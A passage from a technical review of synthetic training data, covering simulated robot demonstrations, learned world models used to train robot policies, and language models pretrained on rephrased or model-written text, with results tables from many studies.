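Tian and colleagues also measured how many simulated demonstrations it takes to match 200 real ones. They fine-tuned their pretrained model for each of four tasks on either 200 real demonstrations or between 200 and 1,600 simulated ones. Sorting trash and wiping a stain took 200 simulated demonstrations, while flipping a package and picking up a named object took about 1,600. These figures understate the simulated total, because the pretraining set already included the four tasks.

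Later experiments fall in the same range. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained π0.5 to pick a named object from among similar ones. The robot lifted the right object in 11 of 50 trials, whether it was trained on 200 real demonstrations or 200 simulated ones. *Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid on three tasks that involve walking and carrying, such as taking a hat to a cabinet. It succeeded in 28 of 60 trials with 100 real demonstrations per task and 26 of 60 with 100 simulated ones.

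In *Getting Out and Getting Back*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a robot hand pick objects off a moving conveyor belt and sort them by color. A policy trained from scratch on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 52% of 50 trials. Adding about 1,500 simulated demonstrations raised this to 86%. The gains were largest in the trials, just over half of the total, where only the simulated data covered the lighting, belt speed or objects. The company's own pretrained model reached 90% with the same mixture, at least as good as its result with 1,000 real demonstrations. For that model, the simulated demonstrations replaced about 900 real ones.

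| Task | Simulated demonstrations | Real demonstrations with a similar result | Simulated per real | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting trash, wiping a stain | 200 | 200 | 1 | Tian and colleagues |
| Flipping a package, picking a named object | about 1,600 | 200 | 8 | Tian and colleagues |
| Picking a named object among similar ones | 200 | 200 | 1 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Three humanoid tasks | 100 per task | 100 per task | about 1 | Yang and colleagues |
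| Sorting from a conveyor belt | 1,500, added to 100 real | 900, added to 100 real | 1.7 | Liu and colleagues |

All of these models were pretrained, so the rates may be worse for a policy trained from scratch. The rates are also rough, since 50 or 60 trials are too few to distinguish policies of similar quality. And they don't hold at every scale. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of simulated demonstrations from 200 to 2,000, the number of lifts rose only from 11 to 15.

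Wei and colleagues estimated how the value of extra data changes. They used a second simulator as a stand-in for the real world, which let them train and test far more policies. If $N_{\text{sim}}$ and $N_{\text{real}}$ are the numbers of demonstrations from the ordinary simulator and from the stand-in, the average squared error in the policy's actions roughly followed

$$\text{error} \propto N_{\text{sim}}^{-0.285}\; N_{\text{real}}^{-0.587}$$

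Doubling $N_{\text{real}}$ cuts this error by a third. Getting the same reduction from simulation takes about four times as many simulated demonstrations, so each further reduction requires adding more demonstrations than the last. The exponents apply only to this block-pushing setup, but the team also found that success leveled off as simulated data grew, and that more "real" data raised the level it reached.

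### What simulated demonstrations cost

Simulated demonstrations can be cheaper than real ones even when eight are needed for each real one. Tian and colleagues put the cost of generating an episode at under $0.003, so 1,600 episodes cost less than $5 and their whole dataset less than $1,900. Yang and colleagues needed 1.0 to 1.7 hours, depending on the task, to teleoperate 50 successful demonstrations on their humanoid. At that pace, 200 demonstrations take four to seven hours. If an operator costs $30 an hour, that is roughly $120 to $200 in labor, excluding the cost of the robot.

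The $0.003 appears to cover only computing. The team generated about 210 hours of data a day on eight graphics cards, so the price works out to about 28 cents per card per hour, which leaves nothing for salaries. It also excludes the work of assembling 3,185 rigid objects and 321 with moving parts, scanning 20 garments, writing the skill scripts and matching the simulated robot to the real one. A large dataset spreads these costs over many episodes, but for a single task they can outweigh the savings. If an engineer needs a week to build the scene and the script, recording 200 real demonstrations is cheaper.

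Setting up a simulation is getting cheaper. Yang and colleagues used an AI agent to turn videos of seven objects and smartphone images of a room into a working simulation, which took 7 hours and 13 minutes and cost $22.82 in subscription fees. They then teleoperated 15 demonstrations per task in the simulator, and a program adapted these to new positions. On eight graphics cards, the program produced successful demonstrations 1.8 times as fast as a person operating the real robot, even though only a quarter to a third of its attempts succeeded. The team also tried generating demonstrations with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but it took at least five hours for 50 and produced none for the hardest task.

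### When real data makes the policy worse

If real demonstrations are worth at least as much as simulated ones, adding some real ones should help. It did for Zhao and colleagues, and in *HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which trained π0 to move an object out of a deep bin. Yang and colleagues got the opposite result.

| Source | Real only | Simulated only | Both | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
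| Dong and colleagues | 70% (35 demonstrations) | 75% | 95% | 20 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 22% (200) | 30% (2,000) | 36% | 50 |
| Yang and colleagues | 46.7% (100 per task) | 66.7% (800 per task) | 53.3% | 60 |

The drop from 66.7% to 53.3% is eight trials in 60, so it could be chance. Yang and colleagues also reported results only for data mixed in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and another ratio might have worked better. But a smaller experiment suggests that the drop has a real cause. The team recorded 25 real demonstrations with a banana on the lower part of a table and generated 25 simulated ones with the banana on the upper part. When the banana was on the upper part, a policy trained on both sets succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, compared with 4 of 5 for one trained on the simulated set alone.

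They then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot and recorded what its camera saw. When they replaced the simulated images with these real ones and kept the simulated actions, the policy succeeded in 5 of 5 trials in both regions. The simulated actions were evidently good enough, so the problem was the mismatch in the images.

The policy had probably learned a shortcut. Every realistic image in its training data showed a banana in the lower region, so a realistic image was itself a cue to reach low. Maddukuri and colleagues ran a similar test without this problem. Their real demonstrations covered only the edges of the work area, but their simulated ones covered all of it. Co-training raised the humanoid's success in the center from 43% to 100%, and the Franka arm's from 11% to 28%. Both kinds of images included objects at the edges, so the policy could learn from these examples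 that the same movement works for both.

Wei and colleagues found that making simulated images look exactly like real ones can reduce a policy's success. In the two-simulator setup, removing every visual difference lowered success slightly, and adding a label that identified the simulator restored it. They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a policy's internal activations, to tell whether an input was simulated or real. The probes were right 74% to 93% of the time even at the policy's last layer, so the policies had kept this information through to the choice of action.

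The reason is that the block moves differently in the two environments, so the right push differs too. A policy that can't tell the environments apart learns a compromise between the two pushes. When the team made the physics identical, removing the visual differences helped. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that performance depends mainly on a balance between representing the two domains alike and keeping them distinguishable. Methods that make the representations more alike can therefore still help. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* reports gains of up to 30% in real-world success from aligning observations jointly with their corresponding actions, so that the policy treats two images alike when they call for the same movement.

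Making simulated images more realistic usually helps as long as they still differ from real ones. Maddukuri and colleagues used a video model to make their simulated recordings more realistic, which raised success by 5% to 10% on average, mostly when data was scarce. Camera position had a larger effect. When they left the simulated camera in its default position, success fell from 95% to 70% on the humanoid's cup task and from 67% to 56% on the Franka arm's task of moving objects to a sink.

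Wei and colleagues found that physics mattered more than appearance for pushing a block, and eliminating the physics gap improved success by 15.5%. But Jin and colleagues found that poor rendering did more harm than wrong friction for policies trained without real data. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. A pushed block can slide or turn at any moment, whereas an object in a firm grip mostly follows the gripper. Co-trained policies also train on real images, so they depend less on the renderer.

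### Which simulated demonstrations help?

A co-trained policy seems to use simulated data mainly in situations that the real data doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues compared a policy's actions on the real robot with the most similar examples in its training data. Most of the matches were real demonstrations, although the data contained ten times as many simulated ones. The simulated matches came in situations missing from the real data. Liu and colleagues describe a robot that approached an object on the conveyor belt as a human operator would and missed it. The robot then accelerated backward along the belt to catch the object, a fast, direct motion typical of the simulated data.

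Such a recovery works only if the simulated action has the same effect in reality. Liu and colleagues tested this by varying how carefully they matched the simulator's cameras, layout and controls to the real system. Careful matching added 18 percentage points on average. Adapting the simulated movements from human demonstrations, instead of generating them with a motion planner, added 10. The uncertainty ranges overlap in many of these comparisons.

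If the value of a simulated demonstration depends on what the real ones lack, some should be much more useful than others. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TUCO*, tested this by choosing 600 demonstrations from a pool of 1,200. They began with 10 successful real attempts per task, made by a policy that had trained in simulation. For each simulated demonstration $i$ and real attempt $\tau_r$, they estimated

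$$X_{ri} = \frac{\partial}{\partial \epsilon} \log p(\tau_r \mid \pi_{\epsilon,i})\Big|_{\epsilon=0}$$

where $\pi_{\epsilon,i}$ is the policy after training gives demonstration $i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. A positive value means that the demonstration makes the successful attempt more likely. The method favors demonstrations with a high total over all 10 attempts, and among those it prefers ones whose effects differ from the effects of the demonstrations it has already chosen.

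The team then trained new policies on the 10 real attempts plus various sets of simulated data and ran 120 real trials with each policy. The tasks included inserting a peg and stacking cubes.

| Training data | Average real-world success |
|---|---|
| 10 real attempts only | 16.7% |
| With all 1,200 simulated demonstrations | 25.8% |
| With 600 chosen at random | 25.8% |
| With the 600 that TUCO chose | 85.8% |

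A well-chosen half of the pool was therefore far more useful than the whole pool. An exchange rate measured with unselected data may understate how much real data simulation can replace. The result also makes it harder to blame the simulator's physics alone when co-training fails, because every demonstration in the pool came from the same simulator. However, the 10 real attempts came from a policy trained on simulated data, so the pool may have contained unusually close matches to them.

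Selection can't help when the simulator can't produce a useful demonstration. Tian and colleagues name tying shoelaces and threading a needle as tasks that are hard to simulate, although their dataset includes folding clothes and pouring liquids. Maddukuri and colleagues also see soft objects and liquids as a limit on co-training, and suggest that video generators and world models could supply the missing data.

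## Can a learned world model stand in for a physics simulator?

Soft objects and liquids are hard to simulate because somebody has to write equations for them. A world model needs no equations because it learns to predict camera images from recordings. In real-robot tests in 2026, policies trained only on data from world models often performed almost as well as policies trained on the same number of real demonstrations. But most of these world models had first learned from many real recordings, and they can show a robot succeeding where a real one would fail.

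### From one image to the next

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, built a small world model with three parts. An encoder $E$ compresses the camera image $o_t$ into a grid of numbers $z_t$. A dynamics network $F$ takes the last $N$ grids and the robot's actions $a$ and predicts the next grid, and a decoder $D$ turns that grid back into an image:

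$$z_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = F(z_{t-N+1:t},\, a_{t-N+1:t}), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} = D(\hat{z}_{t+1})$$

$F$ can be trained on any recording that pairs images with actions. The next recorded image is the training target, much as the next token is in a language model's pretraining. If a gripper has closed on the mug's handle and the command is to lift, $F$ learns to output a grid that decodes to an image with the mug slightly higher, without anyone entering the mug's weight or friction.

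To simulate a whole attempt, the program feeds $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ back into $F$ along with the next action, and repeats. A policy or a person can therefore act inside the model, and researchers call these attempts "imagined". Wang's model produces 15 small images a second on one consumer graphics card.

A physics simulator stores a mug's exact position, so a program can check whether the mug is in the sink. With a world model that outputs only images, a person or a reward model has to judge the result.

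Many developers start from a general video model and fine-tune it on recordings of their robot. NVIDIA's Cosmos models, which several of the teams below used, learned from millions of hours of real-world data, according to NVIDIA's *R²D²*. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate visual worlds that a user can control. *DreamFAR* (2026), from Amazon, instead describes a dynamics network that learns from robot recordings alone.

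### How small errors become false successes

Errors accumulate when a model predicts from its own predictions. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, and each step multiplies the existing error by at most $L$. After $T$ steps, the error $e_T$ satisfies

$$e_T \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{T-1})$$

At ten steps a second, a 20-second attempt has 200 steps. If the model misplaces the mug by up to 0.1 millimeters at each step and $L$ is 1, the error can reach 2 centimeters, enough for the gripper to miss the handle. If $L$ is 1.02, the error can reach 26 centimeters. Contact tends to raise $L$, because a finger that arrives slightly too far left may knock the mug over instead of gripping it.

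*DreamFAR* compares how fast four models drift. All four were trained on the same 3,500 hours of public robot data, then used to predict a minute of video from recorded actions in each of 1,000 unfamiliar episodes. The paper measures drift with FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. Over the minute, DreamFAR's FID rose from 15 to 32 and Cosmos-Predict 2.5's from 30 to 73. Wang's model stayed above 180 and turned blurry within ten seconds, although it had run stably for more than ten minutes when trained on one task at a time.

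A model can also lose track of objects that leave the picture. In one test, a robot put bottles in a bin, and its wrist camera turned away from the bin and back. A version of DreamFAR without long-term memory showed an empty bin, and a version that stored images at fixed intervals showed the wrong bottles. The final design, which stores an image whenever the robot makes or breaks contact, showed the right bottles.

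When a world model is used to train a policy, predicting the wrong outcome is worse than producing a blurry image. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded actions in a world model and examined 50 clips in which the robot interacted with an object. The real robot had failed in 20 of them. A model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations showed a success in 11 of those 20, probably because it had trained on so few failures. After further training on the policy's own real attempts, including failed ones, it showed a false success in only one. False failures rose slightly, from 2 to 4 of the 30 real successes.

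RL can exploit these false successes, just as it exploits mistakes in a physics simulator. Suppose a policy tries 100 grips inside the model. Five would hold a real mug, and ten others only seem to work because the model shows the mug sticking to a fingertip. All 15 earn the same reward, so training reinforces them all, even though two-thirds would fail on the real robot.

Errors can also inflate a policy's estimates of future reward. Many RL methods train a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the total reward that will follow action $a$ in state $s$. If generated data adds an error $\epsilon_k$ at the $k$-th step from there, then Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSample*, approximate the error in $Q$ as

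$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\epsilon_0 + \gamma \epsilon_1 + \gamma^2 \epsilon_2 + \cdots\right]$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a constant error of 0.01 per step adds up to 1, which equals the reward for a success.

Xue's team trained a robot by RL to insert a block into a matching hole. After each real attempt, a world model predicted what would have happened if the actions had been slightly different. RL on real attempts alone reached 63% success, and adding the generated data raised this to 95%. That result relied on balancing generated successes against generated failures and on limiting the use of generated data while the policy was still uncertain. Without that limit, success was 61%, no better than with real attempts alone, and people had to correct the robot more often. But removing both safeguards gave 86%, after much longer training, so inflated estimates may not fully explain the 61% result.

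### Generating a video, then recovering the actions

*DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents generated videos of a robot doing tasks that nobody had demonstrated on it. The NVIDIA-led team fine-tuned a video generator on 2,884 recordings of a teleoperated humanoid picking things up and putting them down. They then gave the generator a photograph of a scene and an instruction such as "water the flowers", and it produced a video of the robot carrying out the instruction.

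The video contained no motor commands, so the team trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates the actions that led from one image to another. They then trained the humanoid model GR00T N1 on 50 generated demonstrations for each of 14 new behaviors. The generator had learned how to water flowers from its earlier training on internet video, and how this robot's arms move from the 2,884 recordings.

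The robot's average score on the new behaviors was 43.2%, compared with 11.2% for a policy trained on the original recordings. In rooms where the team had recorded nothing, the score rose from 0% to 28.5%. The scoring was lenient, with partial credit for steps such as grasping the right object. In the candle-lighting task, the robot earned full marks for bringing the lighter to the candle. Scores ranged from 10% for closing a lunchbox to 95% for watering flowers, with ten trials per task.

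The generated demonstrations helped less with tasks where the team could record more real ones. On four humanoid tasks, 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task gave an average score of 37%. Adding 300 generated ones per task raised it to 46%, while using 100 real ones raised it to 69%.

A larger test inside the RoboCasa simulator gave a similar result. With 100 ordinary simulated demonstrations per task, average success was 32.1%. Adding about 10,000 generated demonstrations per task raised it to 39.9%, but adding 200 ordinary ones raised it to 49.6%. Generated data also hurt some tasks. Turning on a microwave became less reliable at all three sizes of the ordinary dataset. At worst, success fell from 73.5% to 52.9%, with each rate measured over about 100 trials.

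Generating the RoboCasa data also required a lot of computing, taking 54 hours on 1,500 graphics cards, or about 20 minutes of one card's time per demonstration. An episode of InternData-A1, the large simulated dataset, took about 40 seconds to generate.

DreamGen's generator takes an instruction as input rather than individual actions, so a policy can't learn by interacting with it. It replaces the script that produces demonstrations in a simulator, but it doesn't compute the result of each movement as a simulator does.

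### Recording demonstrations inside the model

DreamFAR responds to each movement, so a person can teleoperate a virtual robot. The operator moves a pair of small control arms, and ten times a second the model generates the images that a real robot's three cameras would record. The program saves the images and commands in the same format as a real demonstration.

The developers tried this with a robot that had to put three bags of chips into a basket. They trained the VLA π0 on 75 real demonstrations, on 75 recorded inside the world model, or on both, and tested each policy in ten real trials. With both sets, the robot completed 63% of the task on average, nearly double what it completed with real demonstrations alone.

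The result is promising, but the combined set was also twice as large. Training a policy on 150 real demonstrations would show how much of the gain came from quantity. *DreamFAR* acknowledges that the test doesn't compare the value of one simulated demonstration with that of one real demonstration.

*DexTouch-WM* (2026) reports a test that kept the number of demonstrations fixed. One policy scored 0.731 across four tasks when trained on 200 real demonstrations per task, and 0.694 when a world model supplied the images and touch readings for half of the demonstrations. The effect differed between policies. The actions in the generated half came from real recordings, so the test measures only the quality of the predicted observations.

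Wang and colleagues replaced all the ordinary demonstrations with ones that people recorded inside a learned world model, 100 per task. They compared the resulting policies with ones trained on 100 ordinary demonstrations, and averaged the results over four real tasks, including threading a rope through clips, and one task in a physics simulator.

| Policy | Average score, recorded in the world model | Average score, ordinary demonstrations |
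|---|---|---|
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

The two smaller policies did about equally well with either kind of data, but π0.5 did clearly worse with the generated data. Each real-world score rests on only ten trials. The method saves less labor than automatic generation because a person still has to steer every demonstration, but it removes the need for a robot and for someone to reset the scene.

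### Practicing on imagined attempts

A policy can also make its own attempts inside the world model. Guo and colleagues did this with π0.5 on five types of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, erasing marks with a tissue, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. Several of these involve soft or loose material that is hard to simulate.

The team first trained the policy on 25 expert demonstrations per task type, which gave an average success rate of 46.0%. The robot then made 50 real attempts at each type, which the team used to correct Ctrl-World, a world model already trained on DROID. Next, the policy made 500 imagined attempts per task type, each starting from a real image. A vision-language model picked out the attempts that appeared to succeed, and the policy trained on these together with the real successes. The team ran the whole cycle twice.

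Success rose to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% after training on the real successes alone, with the same number of real attempts. Each average covers 250 real trials, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The world model helps because it can generate many attempts from one starting position. If the real robot failed to pick up the scoop, some imagined attempts from the same image might succeed, giving the policy an example of what to do there. The gain was largest for drawing a circle, where success was 78% with the world model and 56% without it.

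The quality of the world model affects how much the policy improves. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes a similar cycle on four real tasks, run with two world models and the same number of attempts allowed for each. The model that followed the robot's actions more closely led to final success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher than the other model, Ctrl-World, with 25 trials per result.

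In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) used RL to train one copy of a VLA in a world model and another in a physics simulator. They then compared the two policies on real robot arms, with 50 trials per task.

| Task | Before RL | After RL in the physics simulator | After RL in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Closing a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
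| Putting an eggplant in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The world model gave better results on three of the four tasks, even though the simulator included copies of the test scenes and the world-model training left these tasks out. But the two versions used different rewards. In the simulator, the policy succeeded so rarely that the team rewarded partial progress, while in the world model, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Part of the difference may come from the rewards, and a better-tuned simulator might have done better. Still, the result shows that a policy can learn useful movements from attempts generated by a world model without exploiting the model's errors so much that it fails on a real robot.

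### Rebuilding a real scene

Reconstructing a real scene as a simulated one is a middle option between hand-built simulators and world models. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system from SceniX, a robotics company that World Labs acquired in July 2026. The developers record the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task. Their software turns these recordings into an interactive 3D scene, which they check by running the same actions in the scene and on the real robot. They then vary the lighting, clutter, physics and camera position to produce thousands of versions.

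According to the company, policies trained entirely in reconstructed scenes learned complex tasks and ran for hours on real robots. The policies used no real training data, but the reconstruction drew on real recorded demonstrations.

*Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined a reconstructed scene with a world model and is one of the strongest tests so far of training on generated data alone. From a few photographs of each task, software estimated the camera's position and built 3D models of the objects. An AI agent then wrote scripts that moved a simulated arm through the task 100 to 150 times. The team used recordings of these simulated runs to fine-tune Cosmos-Predict 2.5 and an inverse dynamics model.

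The fine-tuned model then generated realistic videos of the task, and the inverse dynamics model recovered the actions from them. The last step was to replay those actions in the reconstructed scene and discard any that failed. In one discarded video, the gripper appeared to succeed, but the replay showed it was in the wrong place.

The team trained π0.5 on different kinds of data and tested it on seven real tasks, including sweeping up trash and slicing a sausage, with 20 trials each.

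| Training data per task | Average real-world success |
|---|---|
| 50 simulated demonstrations | 8.6% |
| 5 real | 14.3% |
| 50 generated, half of them failing the replay check | 24.3% |
| 50 generated, all passing the check | 55.0% |
| 50 real | 63.6% |
| 50 generated and a few real | 65.7% |

Generated data was somewhat worse than real data. The gap for π0.5 alone could be due to chance, but a second type of policy showed a similar gap. Including videos that failed the replay check cut the success rate by more than half. Masking the simulated recordings mattered even more. Before fine-tuning, the team removed everything from them except the arm and the objects it handled. Without this step, π0.5's success rate averaged about 4%.

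The very low score for simulated data is weak evidence about simulation in general. Fifty raw demonstrations are a weak baseline, since MolmoBot did well with a much larger and more varied simulated set. In a test with altered surroundings, the generated data gave 48.6% success against 16.4% for real data, but the team had varied the backgrounds and lighting only in the generated images.

### Was real data saved or only moved?

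The table shows what each world model needed before it could produce training data.

| Source | Real robot data behind the world model | What the model then produced |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | 2,884 recordings | 50 demonstrations for each new behavior |
| Wang and colleagues | About 600 recordings per task | 100 demonstrations per task |
| *DreamFAR* | A large internal set (3,500 hours in the public-data version) | 75 demonstrations |
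| Guo and colleagues | DROID, plus 100 attempts per task type | 1,000 attempts per task type |
| Sharma and colleagues | Open X-Embodiment | Attempts for RL |
| Jiang and colleagues | None, only photographs | 50 demonstrations per task |

Wang's experiment still needed real data, but at an earlier stage. The team recorded 600 real episodes per task to replace 100 real demonstrations. These episodes were easier to record because the robot could move the objects around without completing the task, and one person needed about six hours per task. But for a single policy, recording the 100 demonstrations would have been simpler. The approach saves work only if people record many more demonstrations in the same model. *WoVR+* (2026) similarly used 500 attempts to train a world model that then generated only 512.

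DreamFAR's much larger training set would not be worth collecting for a single task such as the basket of chips, but the model covers more than 1,000 tasks. DreamGen used 2,884 recordings of one kind of movement to support 14 new behaviors without new teleoperation.

World models most clearly make real-robot training more efficient when they learn from the policy's own attempts. Guo and colleagues got more improvement from the same number of real attempts. On five tasks, including the block insertion, Xue and colleagues found that using generated data cut the average number of real-robot training steps from 56,000 to 23,000 and raised success from 56% to 82%. Their world model learned from the policy's real attempts and 20 demonstrations per task rather than a large robot dataset, though it started from Cosmos.

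Jiang and colleagues used no real robot recordings, but they relied on a physics simulator to teach the world model how the arm moves and to check its output. That check depends on the accuracy of the simulator's physics, so it will be least reliable for the soft objects and liquids that make world models attractive. Attempts on a real robot are still the better check for those materials.

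## Can language models learn from text that language models wrote?

A language model can write training text much as a world model generates robot video. Generated text is already part of ordinary pretraining, and mixing it with real web text can make training several times faster. But rewriting a page adds no facts beyond those in the page and the model rewriting it. If each new model learns only from text written by the previous one, rare words and facts gradually disappear.

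### Three ways to write training text

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "ok so my kettle was full of white crud, turns out its limescale!! half vinegar half water, boil it, leave an hour, rinse twice". The table shows three kinds of training text that a generator (the model that writes it) could produce on this subject.

| Recipe | Generated text | Source of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Limescale leaves a white deposit in kettles. To remove it, boil equal parts vinegar and water, leave the mixture for an hour and rinse twice. | The page |
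| Questions and answers | What removes limescale from a kettle? Equal parts vinegar and water, boiled and left for an hour. | The page |
| Textbook-style writing | Hard water contains calcium bicarbonate. Heating turns some of it into calcium carbonate, which settles on the kettle as limescale. Exercise: explain why an acid removes it. | Mostly the generator |

A model generating textbook-style text receives only a keyword or an outline, so the facts have to come from its own training. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known. Rephrasing existing text had overtaken this approach by 2025, according to *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), a report from the data company DatologyAI. The report lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported using rephrased text or gaining from it.

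Training a model on a rewritten page can help because the returns from repeating the original usually diminish after about four passes, a finding from earlier work that Yu and Xiong (2026) cite in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. Rewriting can also supply formats that are rare on the web. DatologyAI estimates that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational, although people mostly use language models through conversation.

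Rewritten text can also pack more information into each token. DatologyAI trained models with 1 billion parameters on two passes through 10 billion tokens of good web text, and the models averaged 45.5% on 14 benchmarks. Replacing the second pass with short summaries of the same pages raised the average to about 47%. Cosmopedia, a textbook-style dataset generated by a larger model, gave nearly the same result, so much of its benefit may come from stating known facts concisely.

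### How much of the mixture should be synthetic?

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison, published as *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic text, using pages or keywords from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The team measured each trained model's loss on 15 collections of ordinary English text. Loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

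| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No faster |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large data budgets |
| Textbook-style text only | Clearly worse |
| Two-thirds textbook-style, one-third web | Worse |
| One-third textbook-style, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

To predict results for larger training sets, the team fitted a curve to the loss of 1-billion-parameter models. If $D$ is the number of training tokens, the curve is

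$$\hat{L}(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $B$, $\beta$ and $E$ are fitted numbers. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion to within about 0.4% on average. The team extended them to 8 trillion tokens, and the mixtures kept their advantage, but that is 40 times more data than any of the models had trained on.

The speedup also depends on what the synthetic text replaces. The web text in this comparison was unfiltered, so it included a lot of badly written material. Rephrasing cleans up such pages, but ordinary filtering would probably have achieved part of the gain.

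In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of rephrased text settled near 30%. For textbook-style text, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller runs and rose with scale. The search included no mixtures between 20% and 50%, so the 30% figure is approximate.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) got their best results with a much higher share of synthetic text, between 60% and 80%. They started from web pages that had passed a quality filter and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on 12 benchmarks for four formats. The best ordinary web dataset in the comparison scored 13.77.

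| Format of the rewritten pages | Rewritten pages only | Half rewritten, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Much of the disagreement about the best share of synthetic text probably arises because the teams measured success differently. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, which is far more varied than rewritten pages. Benchmarks consist largely of questions, which the structured formats resemble. Niklaus and colleagues found that these formats raised scores most on reading comprehension and factual knowledge, while scores on two tests of everyday common sense were below the web baseline. A developer who wants a model to answer questions may therefore prefer more synthetic text than one who wants it to model all kinds of writing.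 As in robot learning, developers have to find the best ratio by experiment.

DatologyAI reports larger gains for its own dataset, BeyondWeb, which consists of selected web pages rewritten in many formats and styles. The company compared 8-billion-parameter models trained on 180 billion tokens, with synthetic text making up 40% of any mixture that included it. The BeyondWeb model needed only 23.2 billion tokens to match the final score of the model trained on web text alone, a 7.7-fold speedup. It matched the final score of the model trained with Nemotron-Synth, a strong public synthetic dataset, 2.7 times faster. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb averaged 60.8% on the benchmarks, compared with 58.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Cosmopedia.

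The 2.7 figure is more informative because the web text behind the 7.7 figure had been filtered very little. BeyondWeb also started from better pages than some of its rivals, and DatologyAI sells the system that produced it.

### Does the student only copy a stronger model?

Training on text from a more capable model is a form of distillation. The model being trained can pick up facts and skills that the stronger model learned from a much larger training set. When the stronger model rewrites existing text, it is therefore hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the rewriting and how much from those added facts and skills.

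One of DatologyAI's experiments shows why this question is hard to answer. A student model trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of web text scored 45.5%, and one trained once on 20 billion unique tokens scored 46.2%. The company then used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to continue documents from the smaller set. Adding 10 billion tokens of these continuations to the real text also gave 46.2%, so they seemed as useful as 10 billion new tokens of web text. But Llama had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so its continuations may have included facts that were not in the student's web text, as *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* acknowledges.

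Beyond a modest size, larger generators mostly don't write better training text, which suggests that rephrasing is not mainly a way to pass on knowledge. DatologyAI found little improvement above 3 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues got better results from a generator with 8 billion parameters than from one with 3 billion, but 70 billion gave no further gain and made rephrased prose less useful. Niklaus and colleagues found that 1 billion was usually enough. A student model with 6.2 billion parameters scored 16.85 when trained on text from their 1-billion-parameter generator and 16.69 on text from one with 27 billion.

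The variety of a generator's text can matter more than how reliably it follows the requested format. Niklaus and colleagues asked two generators of equal size for math problems with solutions. Qwen 3 followed the format in all of 1,000 samples, while SmolLM2 wrote a complete solution in only 68%, yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:". SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting, so variety may not fully explain the result.

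Some evidence suggests that text from an equal or weaker model can help. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved on a factual task by training on its own rephrasings. In the paper's own tests, a student five times larger gained more from the same generator. If the student were only catching up with the generator, one would expect the larger student to gain less.

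A limit from information theory, the data processing inequality, applies even so. Let $W$ be the state of the world, $S$ the source text, $\theta$ the generator's parameters and $S'$ the text it writes. If the generator uses nothing else except random numbers, then

$$I(W; S') \le I(W; S, \theta)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Rephrasing can't reveal who won an election that took place after the last page was written. A generator can work out a total from two prices on a page, but the total follows from what the page already contains.

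The student can still learn more from $S'$ than it did from $S$, because training extracts only part of what a text contains. In the kettle example, the student has one chance to predict "vinegar" in the original sentence, after a particular run of misspelled words. In the question-and-answer version, it has to predict the same word in a different context, closer to the way a user might ask. Rephrasing thus puts known facts in a better form and repeats them in more varied ways.

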